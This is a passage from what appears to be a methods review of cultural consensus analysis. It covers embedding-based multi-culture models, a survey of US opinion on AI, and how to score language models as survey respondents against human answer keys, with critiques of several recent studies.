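In all these models, an answer key is just a list. Knowing a community's answers to 40 questions about manners doesn't help with the forty-first, however similar it is. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, replace the list with a formula based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word, a text or an image, so that similar things usually get similar numbers. Group v's answer to question k is

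Tᵥₖ = φₖ · ωᵥ,

where φₖ is the embedding of the thing respondents are rating, and ωᵥ is a set of weights for that group. The dot means that the model multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight and adds up the results. If a group considers motorcycles and chainsaws dangerous, the model will probably predict a high rating for a quad bike that nobody has rated. Competence, response biases and item difficulty work as in the continuous model.

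The other new feature is that the researcher doesn't choose the number of groups. The model uses a Dirichlet process, a prior distribution that allows an unlimited number of groups. We can picture the population as a stick. The first group gets a piece of random length, the second gets a random part of what remains, and so on. The pieces soon become tiny, so only a limited number of groups have any members in a real sample. Gürkan and Suchow also cap the number of groups to save computing time.

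Researchers tested the model on 40 data sets. In one, 5,000 internet users had rated jokes, and in another, 210 people had judged the leadership of 293 individuals. Others covered the healthiness of food and the danger of technologies and activities, and 33 came from a study in which people judged traits of computer-generated faces. For each data set, the model learned from about 80% of the items and predicted ratings of the rest. R-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a model explains, averaged .33 with one answer key and .41 with several, while the typical error fell from .22 to .20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The continuous model without embeddings explained almost none of the variation, because it can't distinguish one new item from another.

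The model found an average of 4.82 groups per data set. Gürkan and Suchow emphasise that a single culture was not the best fit for any of the 40 data sets, although 23 had a majority culture containing at least half of the respondents.

The claim that every data set has several cultures is weaker than it sounds, because they count any group with at least one member. A single eccentric rater can therefore make the difference between one culture and two. They also report the entropy of the memberships, which is low when nearly everyone is in one group. The table converts it into the number of equal-sized groups that would have the same entropy:

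| What people rated | Groups found | Equivalent equal-sized groups | R-squared, one key | R-squared, several keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age of a face | 2 | 1.0 | .40 | .42 |
| Whether a face looks Asian | 6 | 1.1 | .19 | .39 |
| Healthiness of food (experts) | 2 | 1.7 | .43 | .43 |
| Whether a face has long hair | 7 | 2.7 | .26 | .55 |
| Whether a face looks like the rater | 3 | 3.0 | .35 | .49 |
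| Leadership | 7 | 4.7 | .31 | .35 |
| How funny a joke is | 12 | 6.5 | .27 | .27 |

For the age of faces, the entropy implies that the second "culture" contained about 3 in 1,000 raters. The 19 food experts apparently split into groups of 15 and 4, but the split didn't improve the predictions.

In the humour data, by contrast, several of the 12 groups are sizeable, but they predicted ratings of new jokes no better than a single key did. Knowing someone's group should have helped if the groups had distinct, stable senses of humour that the embeddings could represent. Finding a joke funny is also close to the private preferences that Romney and colleagues exclude from consensus analysis.

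Even if the predictive gain is real, the groups may not be cultures. Whether a face "looks like me" has a different right answer for each rater, so the three nearly equal groups may just be people who look different from one another. For the ratings of Asian faces, R-squared doubled even though about 98% of the raters were in one group, and the typical error hardly changed, from .28 to .27. The other 2% or so can't easily explain the doubling, so the average gain in R-squared may partly have other causes.

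The prior may add groups. In a Dirichlet process whose main setting, the concentration parameter, is 1, the expected number of groups among N respondents before any data is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. This is about 5.9 for 210 respondents and 9.1 for 5,000. The data can change these numbers substantially, but the expected number under the prior still grows with the sample, even if the real number of keys stays the same. An analyst with thousands of respondents can therefore expect some small groups that don't correspond to any distinct set of beliefs.

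The number of groups also depends on the rest of the model. Gürkan and Suchow refitted the leadership data while holding one feature constant at a time:

| Version of the model | Groups | R-squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 6 | .35 |
| Same scale bias for everyone | 1 | .31 |
| Same shift bias for everyone | 2 | .25 |
| Same competence for everyone | 10 | .23 |
| Same difficulty for every item | 8 | .24 |

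The full model has seven groups in the main comparison and six in this one. It makes sense that the model needs more groups when it can't describe anyone as a poor informant. But the same 210 people can be one culture or six depending on whether the model lets them stretch the rating scale differently, and the predictions change little either way. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat the number of groups as a fact about the population.

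The embeddings are more convincing. When Gürkan and Suchow shuffled them among the people whose leadership the participants had judged, R-squared fell to zero. Trained on 10% of the items, the model still had an R-squared of .17, and it reached full accuracy with 65%. This could save a researcher many interviews. However, a group's estimated key can contain only patterns that the embeddings express. If one of a community's rules of etiquette doesn't fit with the others, a formula that works by similarity will probably miss it, and people are likely to want advice about such rules.

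For large samples, Gürkan and Suchow also propose a simpler procedure that works with many existing consensus models. It puts everyone in one group, estimates a key, and finds the person who agrees with it least. If that person's agreement is below a threshold, the procedure starts a new group from their answers, reassigns everyone to the key they fit best, and repeats. The researcher has to set the threshold, so the procedure brings back the choice the prior was supposed to remove.

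A good way to choose the number of groups is to hide some of each respondent's answers and check how well the model predicts them with different numbers of groups. An extra group that doesn't improve these predictions is of little use, even if a criterion or a prior favours it.

### Four groups of opinion about AI

In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) applied a version without embeddings to a survey of 2,105 US adults from September 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents answered 62 questions on four-point scales. The questions covered AI's possible harms and benefits, which uses of it are responsible, how well it is regulated, whom respondents trust to oversee it, and what role it has played in problems such as political polarisation.

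The model found four groups, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members. On a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), their answers differed most on these subjects:

| Subject | Group 1 (58%) | Group 2 (24%) | Group 3 (10%) | Group 4 (8%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less personal interaction | .30 | .77 | .01 | .89 |
| Smarter technology | .11 | .55 | .03 | .93 |
| Automating manufacturing jobs | .18 | .75 | .02 | .94 |
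| Trust in universities to set standards | .35 | .82 | .02 | .97 |
| AI's role in threats to democracy | .50 | .67 | .04 | .96 |

The groups disagreed most about the automation of manufacturing jobs. They agreed more about the lack of transparency in AI decisions, which every group except group 4 considered a serious concern.

Groups 3 and 4 are hard to interpret. Group 3 was consistently the most negative and group 4 the most positive, and both were close to the ends of the scale on all five subjects in the table. They could be committed pessimists and enthusiasts, or they could include many people with a mild general attitude who habitually choose the first or last option. The model estimates each person's response biases, but if these biases average zero within each group, as in the 2014 model, a habit shared by a whole group becomes part of its key.

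Group 2 is better evidence of a distinct outlook. Its members worried about AI's possible harms but also trusted the organisations overseeing AI and thought it was well regulated. A general tendency to give positive or negative answers wouldn't produce that combination.

Gürkan and Suchow found that age, gender and location explained little about who belonged to which group. Government workers, people earning over $100,000 and non-Christians tended slightly towards negative views. They conclude that attitudes to AI come from shared knowledge and perspectives that demographic categories don't capture. If this is right, splitting the sample by demographics beforehand would have missed the groups. But we'd also expect weak links with demographics if some of the groups reflect people's habits in using a rating scale, so this result doesn't settle what the groups are.

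### Hazards in practice

Researchers can check for response style by correlating the groups' keys. If groups differ only in that one uses higher numbers or spreads its answers more widely, their keys should correlate almost perfectly on the logit scale. The three health keys correlated at only .56 to .68, so those groups probably differed in more than how they used the slider. Estimation error also lowers such correlations, especially in groups of 13 or 14 people. Reversing the wording of half the questions, or adding some whose answers nobody disputes, would give more evidence of how people use the scale.

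Small minorities are easy to miss. Even if a model can detect a group of six, a random sample needs about 210 people to have a 95% chance of including six members of a community that makes up 5% of the population. The group size needed also depends on how much the community's answers differ from the majority's. By a rough calculation for the strong consensus model, with 100 respondents and 40 questions, it would take about four people for the BIC to favour a separate key if they differed from the majority on ten questions, and about nine if they differed on five. A researcher interested in a particular minority should deliberately recruit more of its members.

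Mixture models also assign each person to exactly one group, although many people move between two. A migrant's daughter may follow one set of rules with her grandparents and another at work. Suppose she gives one community's answer to seven of the ten disputed questions and the other's to three. At a competence of .7, the model assigns her to the first community with a probability of .999 and counts the other three answers as mistakes. That probability measures how strongly her answers favor one key over the other, not how much of her life that key describes. Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that real cultures overlap and change, and that people may follow different norms in different settings.

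A competence score applies only to the key used to calculate it. Someone with a competence of .7 in one of the two etiquette communities matches that community's key on 34 of the 40 questions, on average. The same answers match the other community's key on only 27, which gives a competence of .35. Someone who ends up in a group alone may match its key perfectly, because that key consists of their own answers. Researchers who compare respondents from different groups therefore have to report whose key they used and how many people's answers it was based on.

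## Entering a language model as a respondent

A language model's answers can be entered into a consensus program as one more row in the table, but the researcher has to make decisions that aren't needed for a person: what counts as one respondent, whose view to ask for, how to present the questions, and whether the model's answers should help determine the key used to score them.

### What one row stands for

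A row can represent a model, a model under one particular prompt, one randomly sampled set of answers, or a persona, meaning a person the researcher describes in the prompt. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) gave each combination of model and prompt its own row. Ten models and six prompts made 60 rows per country, which they combined with people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values.

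Sixty such rows contain much less information than sixty people. They violate local independence, because a model that gets a custom wrong under one prompt will usually get it wrong under the next. (Different models can share mistakes too.)

Sampling a model repeatedly doesn't solve this. Researchers can raise the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, and collect ten slightly different sets of answers. But the sets differ mainly on questions where the model has no firm answer, and they repeat its firm mistakes. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, described 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey to two models, one participant at a time, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as that person. Answers from repeated runs with the same description varied only 12% as much as real people's answers vary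 for reasons the description doesn't cover.

Giving a model different personas makes its answers more varied, but the variation doesn't match that found among people. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026), six models answered 100 World Values Survey questions as Americans with given characteristics. Kumagae and Kaneko compared the distance from each real person's full set of answers to the nearest persona's with the distance to the nearest other real person's. A ratio of 1 would mean that the personas cover the population as well as a second sample of people. The models' ratios were between 1.20 and 1.28. A generator that drew each answer independently from the real answer shares did better, at 1.16, although it had the advantage of using the real answers. For three of the models, the personas clustered around typical profiles and left less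 typical people uncovered.

In most studies, one row should therefore stand for one model. The researcher should combine repeated runs into that row and record the model's version and settings. The version matters because developers retire models. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 for *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, and OpenAI retired the model that summer.

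### Own views and predicted views

People in a consensus study usually report their own views. A model told to answer as "someone from" a country instead has to predict what a typical person there would say. Its best strategy is to give the most common answer to every question, even though almost nobody's own views are that typical.

A model that predicts the group's majority answer can get a very high competence score. Suppose each member of a group has a competence of .6, and so gives the group's answer to 80% of true-false questions. A model that always gave the majority answer of just five members would give the group's answer to 94% of the questions and have a competence of .88, higher than nearly everyone in the group. The score would be correct, because the model's answers would match the key that well, but the model would be a good forecaster of the group rather than an unusually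 knowledgeable member.

Small changes in a prompt can also change the task. Most of Pothugunta and Lalor's prompts ask how someone from the country would answer, but one asks for a "culturally appropriate answer" and another tells the model that it is a citizen taking a survey. If most people in a country cross the road on a red light but think it wrong, a prediction of their behaviour will differ from the appropriate answer. Some survey questions have no answer that a group could share. One in the World Values Survey asks how often the respondent's family has gone without enough food in the past year. A person who answers "often" is describing their own family's circumstances, so the answer shouldn't be scored as ignorance of the culture.

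Strimling and colleagues' study shows how much the task matters. They paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a church, and had 555 Americans rate how appropriate a selection of the combinations were, from 0 to 9. They then asked models to estimate the average ratings. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any of the 555 people's own ratings. Three later models beat at least 96% of the people, even with the models' estimates rounded to whole numbers.

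Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that someone who rates appropriateness is reporting a shared norm as they perceive it, not a private preference. This is partly right, and consensus analysis relies on the same idea. But about 40 people rated each combination, and the typical standard error of their average was .32, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 and that a typical person would miss the average by about 1.6 points. Some of that gap must come from personal opinions and different ways of using the scale. By a rough calculation, averaging about six people's ratings would reduce the error to GPT-4.5's level. Predicting a country's norms as well as six residents combined is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model understands the norms better than each of them. The model also made some bad mistakes, such as rating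 reading in church at 2.7 when people's average was 6.4.

Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern with personas. Real people's answers had a correlation of .44 with the typical answer for someone of their description. The two models' answers were closer to typical, with correlations of .59 and .55, but their correlations with the answers of the particular person described were only .28 and .26. If a model captured only what is typical for the description, we'd expect its correlation with the person to be the product of their two correlations with the typical answer, as in the consensus model for ratings. That product is .59 × .44 = .26 for one model and .55 × .44 = .24 for the other, so very little of the observed correlation is left that could reflect knowledge of the individual.

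The simplest remedy is to give people and models the same task. The researcher can ask everyone what people in the community consider proper, or ask everyone to predict the most common answer. The researcher can also usefully run the model without naming a community, since most users don't say where they are from when they start a conversation. A model might score .8 when the prompt names the community and .4 when it doesn't. A developer would want to know both scores, because the first measures how well the model can predict a community's answers when told which community it is, and the second is closer to what users will get.

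### Wording, order and language

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much a model's apparent culture depends on the format of the questions. They gave five leading models 180 opinion questions for which they had results from 15 countries. Sometimes they reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number, neither of which changes a question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than .114, the standard deviation between countries. Reversing the options could therefore make a model appear to move from one country's opinions to another's.

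Similar effects appeared when models compared job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of six cultural dimensions. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach also changed the results significantly, but for a different set of three.

An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that the model valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues reproduced an unequal ranking when they offered no neutral option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

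They also tried to steer the models towards particular countries, and concluded that this fails. With an optimised prompt, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from a country's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. This comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the human data are national results, which average out individual differences, while a model has to choose one option per question. Many individual citizens would also be further from their country's average than a neighbouring country's average is.

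These models date from 2024, and later evidence on how much prompts affect answers is mixed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about .20 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the model tested was small, with 3.5 billion parameters. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) finds that personas' answers vary systematically between prompts with the same meaning, and proposes a significance test designed to give stable results across wordings. In contrast, *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports that small changes to the general instruction made little difference when models saw half of a person's answers and predicted the rest, perhaps because those answers gave the models much more information than the instruction did. Pothugunta and Lalor fitted a separate consensus model for each of their six prompts, and found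 that the subject of the questions and the type of country mattered more than the prompt's wording.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without naming a country. Naming the country brought the answers closer to those of that country's people than asking in the local language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore try different cultural instructions before paying for translations. But if the community's members will use the model in their own language, the test should include that language, so that it covers the answers they will see.

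Context also matters, because a model has only its training and the prompt to draw on, while people bring the same memories and loyalties to every question. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that earlier material in the prompt can shift a model's answers up or down, and that the framing can determine whether the model gives any valid answers under some personas. The paper recommends averaging over several prompts or using a full factorial design, which tests every combination of the prompt features being varied. For example, three wordings, two option orders and two response formats would make 12 versions of each question.

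Researchers can score a model's answers to the 12 versions in two ways. They can score each version separately and average the scores, which estimates how well the model does under a typical prompt. Or they can score its most common answer to each question across the versions, which estimates how well it does when its inconsistencies cancel out and will usually give a higher number. The average is more relevant to users, who ask a question once. Researchers should choose between the two before they see the results, and report the range across versions either way. Khan and colleagues recommend preregistration because anyone who tries enough formats can find one that supports a preferred conclusion.

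Reversing the options also helps identify guesses. If a model chooses "yes" or "no" according to which comes first, it is effectively guessing, and the researcher can record "don't know". A consistent answer can still be wrong, as with Boster's retest of the manioc growers.

### Why models shouldn't help set the key

The last choice is whether to estimate the answer key from people and models together or from people alone. Including the models can produce badly wrong results, as a small example shows.

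Ten people, each with a competence of .6, answer a list of true-false questions. The researcher adds ten copies of one language model, whose true competence is .5, and the copies all give identical answers. The expected corrected matches are:

- .6 × .6 = .36 for two people
- .6 × .5 = .30 for a person and a copy
- 1 for two copies, where local independence would give .5 × .5 = .25

If we count a person's match with themselves as .36 and a copy's match with itself as 1, the table of corrected matches has only two eigenvalues above zero. These are also the eigenvalues of a two-by-two table with 3.6 and 10 on the diagonal and 3 in the other two cells. They add up to 13.6 and multiply to 3.6 × 10 − 3 × 3 = 27, so they are about 11.2 and 2.4.

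The ratio is 4.6, well above the customary 3. Every loading is positive, and the average is .69, so the data pass all the usual tests for a single culture. The estimates are nevertheless badly wrong:

| | True value | Estimated from everyone | Estimated from people only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence of each person | .60 | .39 | .60 |
| Competence of the model | .50 | .98 | .50 |
| Share of the key that is right | | 75% | 98% |

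The program treats the copies' perfect agreement as evidence of near-perfect knowledge. At a competence of .98, each copy's vote has a weight of about 4.8, compared with .8 for each person's. The ten copies outweigh the ten people by about six to one, so the estimated key is the model's answers, a quarter of which are wrong. The people then get low scores for disagreeing with the model.

With only two copies of the model's row, a least-squares fit already reverses the order, giving the model a competence of .62 and the people .59. The distortion is smaller when people greatly outnumber the copies. With 1,000 people and 60 identical rows, the model would score about .57. Pothugunta and Lalor's joint tables are probably closer to this case, because national samples in the World Values Survey are large and the 60 model rows weren't identical. A sample of two dozen informants is too small to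 reduce the distortion this way.

A better procedure is to fit the consensus model to the people alone, check that they share a key, and fix the results before scoring any language model. This gives a human-only key and a competence Dᵢ for each person i. According to the formula that Romney and colleagues derived, the model's expected corrected match with person i is Dᵢ times the model's own competence. Each person therefore provides one equation with one unknown. The least-squares solution is

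model's competence = Σ DᵢCᵢ / Σ Dᵢ²,

where Cᵢ is the model's corrected match with person i, and Σ means adding up over all the people. Well-informed people count for more, since matching them is better evidence of knowledge. In the example, the formula gives (10 × .6 × .30)/(10 × .36) = .50, which is correct. Adding more copies changes nothing, because the researcher scores each copy separately and copies never match against one another.

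The researcher could instead mark the model's answers against the human-only key, as in an ordinary test. This would give about .48 in the example, which is slightly too low because one in 50 of the key's answers is wrong. With a less certain key, the underestimate would be larger.

The formula assumes neutral guessing, so it can give misleading results if a language model strongly favours "yes". In that case the researcher can use the true/false model with guessing bias, keep the people's estimates fixed, and estimate only the language model's competence and bias. The same approach works for ratings. If the researcher first fits the continuous model to people's ratings alone, the language model's shift bias measures how much stricter or more lenient its ratings are than theirs.

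### Baselines and margins of error

A competence of .5 is hard to judge without a baseline, and the most useful one is a random member of the group. To get it, the researcher leaves out one person, estimates the competences from the others, and scores that person with the formula used for the model. Repeating this for everyone gives a range of human scores. Without leaving each person out, people would have a small advantage over the model because their own answers helped determine the standard.

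The next baseline is the most common answer among people who aren't in the scoring group. In the example, the majority answers of five other members would score .88. A model at .7 would beat a typical member at .6, but the developer would still get better answers by asking five members and using the majority answer. Another useful baseline is a respondent who answers "yes" to everything. If the group's answer is "yes" to 70% of the questions, this respondent scores .4 without knowing any of the answers, which is another reason to reverse the wording of half the questions.

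*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a formal test for comparing a model with a group's human members. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as the left-out person does. If it does for at least half the people, the test supports using the model in place of a person.

That test requires the same people to answer every question. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version without this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of questions, picks three people's answers to each, and replaces one of the three with the model's answer. It then compares agreement before and after the replacement. The model passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 data sets, and models passed in 95 of 201 combinations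 when each used its best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task, and no model passed on one data set where people's agreement was .90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A model can pass even if it is less competent than the group's members. By a rough calculation for true-false questions, in a group with a competence of .6, a model with a competence of just over .44 would pass given enough questions, because the test tolerates a small loss. This is reasonable for someone who wants cheap labels, but a developer who wants to know whether the model is as well informed as a local needs a stricter margin. The people must also agree enough with each other for the test to be meaningful. Omar and colleagues recommend agreement of at least .2 (a mean competence of about .45), because random answers can start to pass when it is below .1.

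Every score also needs a margin of error. The usual method is the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new sample of questions and people from the original data, with replacement, reruns the whole analysis on it, and repeats both steps perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the 95% confidence interval. The researcher resamples both questions and people because other questions about manners or other members of the community might have given a different result.

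Drawing with replacement means that some people appear twice in a sample, and a person matches their own duplicate perfectly, so the identical-copies problem arises with people too. The fit should therefore skip any pair made up of the same person twice, just as it skips the diagonal of the table.

A short questionnaire leaves a lot of uncertainty about a model's competence. With 40 true-false questions, the 95% interval for a model with a true competence of .5 would run from roughly .23 to .77. In the example with ten people, the difference between the model's .5 and the people's average of .6 would reach twice its standard error only with about 325 questions. Omar and colleagues find that about 100 questions are often enough for their test, but that test only has to establish that replacing a person does little harm. Running the model more times on the same questions doesn't help much,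 because it reduces only the randomness in the model's answers to those questions.

If the group contains subcultures, the language model needs a separate score for each. As with the people in the two etiquette communities, a model that scores .7 against one key may score only .35 against the other, and a single score would hide the difference. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group, Omar and colleagues found that a model that follows the larger group usually passes their test, whatever the smaller group believes. They recommend running the test separately in each group when the model is meant to represent both, though the intervals will be wider for small groups.

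A score of .35 also doesn't prove that the model lacks information about the second community. It may have answered for the first because nothing in the prompt indicated otherwise. The researcher can test this by naming each community in turn and scoring the answers against both keys. If naming the second community raises the score on that community's key to .7, the developer mainly has to make sure the model is told which community the user comes from. If the score stays at .35, asking users where they come from won't help.

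## What studies of language models have found

Researchers have published very few consensus analyses of language models. One early experiment, *Assessing Common Ground through Language-based Cultural Consensus* (2024), drew on the idea but didn't estimate an answer key or anyone's competence, so its result is mainly of historical interest. Domanski, Rudinger and colleagues collected short talks about sport from museum visitors, some of whom knew a lot about it and some very little. They showed people and models one transcript from each group and asked which was more like a third. GPT-4 chose correctly 58% of the time, people 54%, and GPT-3.5 50%, the level expected by chance. On 42 questions, GPT-4's lead over people was less than two correct answers.

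Pothugunta and Lalor went much further in 2026 and fitted consensus models to the answers of both people and language models.

### Ten models and the World Values Survey

Their data cover 146 questions in 12 domains. Five of the ten models are versions of Qwen, and the others are Phi-3, GPT-4o, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and two versions of Llama. Pothugunta and Lalor set the temperature to 0, so that each model would give its most probable answer. They call Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands "single-culture" because these countries have little ethnic diversity, and they call the other five countries (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States) "multi-culture".

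In their first analysis, Pothugunta and Lalor put a country's people and its 60 model rows into one table and estimated the competence of people and models together. People had the highest average competence in several domains, including well-being, migration and political participation. In some others, models scored higher than people. GPT-OSS came closest to the estimated answer key on corruption and religion, and the largest Qwen model did well on economic values, ethics and security. They warn that a higher score means closer agreement with the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge.

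In the second analysis, they fitted one consensus model to the people and another to the language models, then compared the results using two measures. Key agreement is the share of questions on which the two answer keys match after rounding to the nearest option. The difference in variance is the share of variance that the first factor explains among the language models, minus the share it explains among people. A positive difference means the language models agree with one another more than people do.

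| Domain | Key agreement, multi-culture | Key agreement, single-culture | Difference in variance, multi-culture | Difference in variance, single-culture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption | .80 | .88 | .228 | .121 |
| Religious values | 1.00 | .80 | .167 | .176 |
| Science and technology | .36 | .48 | .202 | .150 |
| Economic values | .28 | .32 | .139 | .082 |
| Well-being | .44 | .36 | −.031 | −.305 |
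| Ethical values | .34 | .50 | −.101 | −.216 |
| Security | .77 | .37 | .080 | −.071 |
| Migration | .25 | .65 | .121 | .085 |
| Political regimes | .24 | .49 | .151 | .040 |
| Political participation | .49 | .41 | .071 | .034 |
| Social capital and trust | .40 | .54 | .045 | −.011 |
| Social norms and stereotypes | .61 | .63 | .042 | .065 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly reached the same answer key as people but agreed on it more strongly, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On science and economic values, the models also agreed with one another more than people did, but their shared answers usually differed from people's. On well-being in single-culture countries, the models' key differed from people's, and the models agreed with one another much less than people did.

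Pothugunta and Lalor tested whether the two groups of countries differ, correcting for 12 tests on each measure. After correction, no difference in key agreement was significant, not even the gaps of .40 for migration and security, because each group contains only five countries. The difference in variance was significant only for well-being, with an adjusted p value of .036. For political regimes and security, the adjusted p value was .093.

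These tests compare one group of countries with the other, so they don't check whether the models inflate agreement at all. We can check this roughly by working back from the published test statistics. For corruption, the average difference across all ten countries is .17, which is about 3.5 standard errors above zero. For religion it is about 4 standard errors, and for science between 6 and 7. The extra agreement in these domains is therefore very unlikely to be an accident of which countries Pothugunta and Lalor chose, but its meaning is less clear.

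### Problems with the measures

Pothugunta and Lalor calculate each respondent's competence by dividing the absolute value of their loading on the first factor by a value near the top of the range. Taking the absolute value hides negative loadings, which are one of the main signs that respondents don't share an answer key.

The method would find a perfect consensus even in a completely divided country. Suppose two equal camps give opposite answers to every question on a four-point scale, so that where one camp answers 1, the other answers 4. The correlation is 1 within a camp and −1 between camps, so a single factor explains all the variance, with positive loadings for one camp and negative loadings for the other. Once the signs are dropped, everybody has a competence of 1. The estimated answer to every question is 2.5, which nobody gave.

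A program may arbitrarily report everyone's loadings as negative. The researcher can fix this by multiplying all the loadings by −1, which keeps the two camps distinct.

Absolute values also give respondents credit when they have no consensus. By a rough calculation, a large group of people who answered five questions at random would have an average competence of about .4 on this measure, when it should be zero.

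The share of variance that the first factor explains also depends on the number of questions in a domain. A correlation ignores each respondent's average answer, so answers to M questions contain only M − 1 independent pieces of information, and the correlation table can't have more than M − 1 factors. The largest factor must explain at least an equal share, 1/(M − 1). With the five questions that Pothugunta and Lalor list for corruption, that minimum is 25%, however little people agree. With 20 questions, it is about 5%. The same level of agreement among people therefore looks stronger in a short domain, and there is less room for the models to exceed it. Pothugunta and Lalor report only differences, so their figure of .228 for corruption could mean a rise from .30 to .53 or from .60 to .83.

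Key agreement isn't comparable across domains either. The corruption questions have four options, from "none of them" to "all of them", and the average answer usually rounds to 2 or 3, so two unrelated keys could match on about half the questions by luck. The science questions have ten options, so matches are harder to get, and missing by one point counts as much as missing by nine. The difference between .80 and .36 therefore isn't good evidence that the models represent attitudes to corruption more accurately than attitudes to science, though they may well do so. The .80 also comes from only 25 comparisons (five questions in each of five countries), of which 20 matched.

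Sixty rows from ten models aren't independent, just as identical copies of one model aren't. Suppose that different models agree with one another as much as people do, with an average correlation of .3, but that each model's six rows are identical. In a domain with many questions, the first factor would then explain about 37% of the variance among the models, compared with 30% in a large sample of people. The repeated rows alone would produce a difference of .07, about as large as several of the smaller differences in the table.

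The differences for corruption, religion and science are too large to be explained this way, but they may result from how the task was set. People gave their own views, while most of the prompts asked the models for a prediction. Ten models that all predict the most common answer will agree with one another far more than the country's people do. To find out whether the models underestimate disagreement, a researcher would have to ask them what share of people would choose each option.

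The result for well-being, the only one to survive correction, is especially doubtful. The five questions ask about hardships in the respondent's own family, such as going without food. In Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, most people probably answer "never" to nearly all of them because they are prosperous, not because they share beliefs. Most of the single-culture countries are also richer than most of the multi-culture ones, so wealth rather than ethnic diversity could explain the difference between the groups. In addition, if someone answers "never" to all five questions, their answers don't vary, so their correlation with anyone else is undefined. There may be a great many such people, and the result depends on how the program handles them.

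Pothugunta and Lalor used ethnic diversity as a proxy for subcultures instead of estimating them. Their index is the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups, and it ranges from .01 in Japan to .66 in Peru. But ethnic groups may not match subcultures, since members of different groups may agree about corruption and two ethnic Greeks may disagree about religion. A mixture model could have estimated the number of answer keys in each country from the same survey data.

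### Models compared with individual people

Other researchers have used majority answers or average ratings as the answer key instead of fitting a consensus model. This doesn't weight respondents' answers by competence, but some of these studies have better comparisons between language models and people.

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked people and models whether they agreed with each of a set of statements and whether most other people would. The 2,046 people, all US residents, each judged 50 of the 4,407 statements, while 35 models judged all of them. A respondent's score combines how often their own view matches the majority's with how often they predict the majority's view correctly. Nguyen and colleagues note that this score resembles competence in the 1986 model.

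Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of people. If treated as an ordinary match rate on yes-or-no questions, that score would correspond to a competence of about .65. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than about a third of people. People had a slight advantage because their own answers helped determine the majority, but the results held up when Nguyen and colleagues corrected for this.

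The answer key is weak for some statements. Only 12 of the 21 people who judged "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it, but a respondent who sided with the other nine was penalized as much as one who rejected a statement that everybody accepted. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying but correctly predicted that most people would accept it. The models' own answers matched their predictions of what most people would say about 90% of the time.

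The scores were also only weakly related to how much people like using a model. For the 24 models rated on LMArena, a website where users compare two models' replies and choose the better one, the correlation between score and rating was .22 and not statistically significant, though with so few models a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored almost the same on common sense, at 78.4% and 76.8%, although users would prefer GPT-4's replies about 63% of the time. Closer agreement with the majority therefore doesn't explain that preference.

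Models do much better when the task is to forecast an average. Strimling and colleagues could compare their models only with people who had given their own ratings. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), 320 people also estimated the averages, and six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Part of the models' advantage comes from choosing extreme ratings less often than people, who often chose them even when estimating an average.

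This is consistent with the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who tested mostly older models and asked for yes-or-no judgements. A model can forecast averages very well and still give answers that differ from the majority's when it isn't asked for a forecast.

### Knowing one country from another

These comparisons with individuals all used American respondents. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, extended the comparison to 90 societies. More than 25,000 people had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in 10 situations, such as laughing at a funeral, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating in each society:

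| Model | Correlation across situations, within a society | Correlation across societies, for one situation | Spread between societies, compared with the survey | Share of people beaten, average (range across societies) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | .86 | .27 | 49% | 55% (5–94%) |
| GPT-5.4 | .83 | .24 | 43% | 46% (2–92%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .83 | .23 | 47% | 82% (17–99%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .87 | .33 | 47% | 58% (4–99%) |

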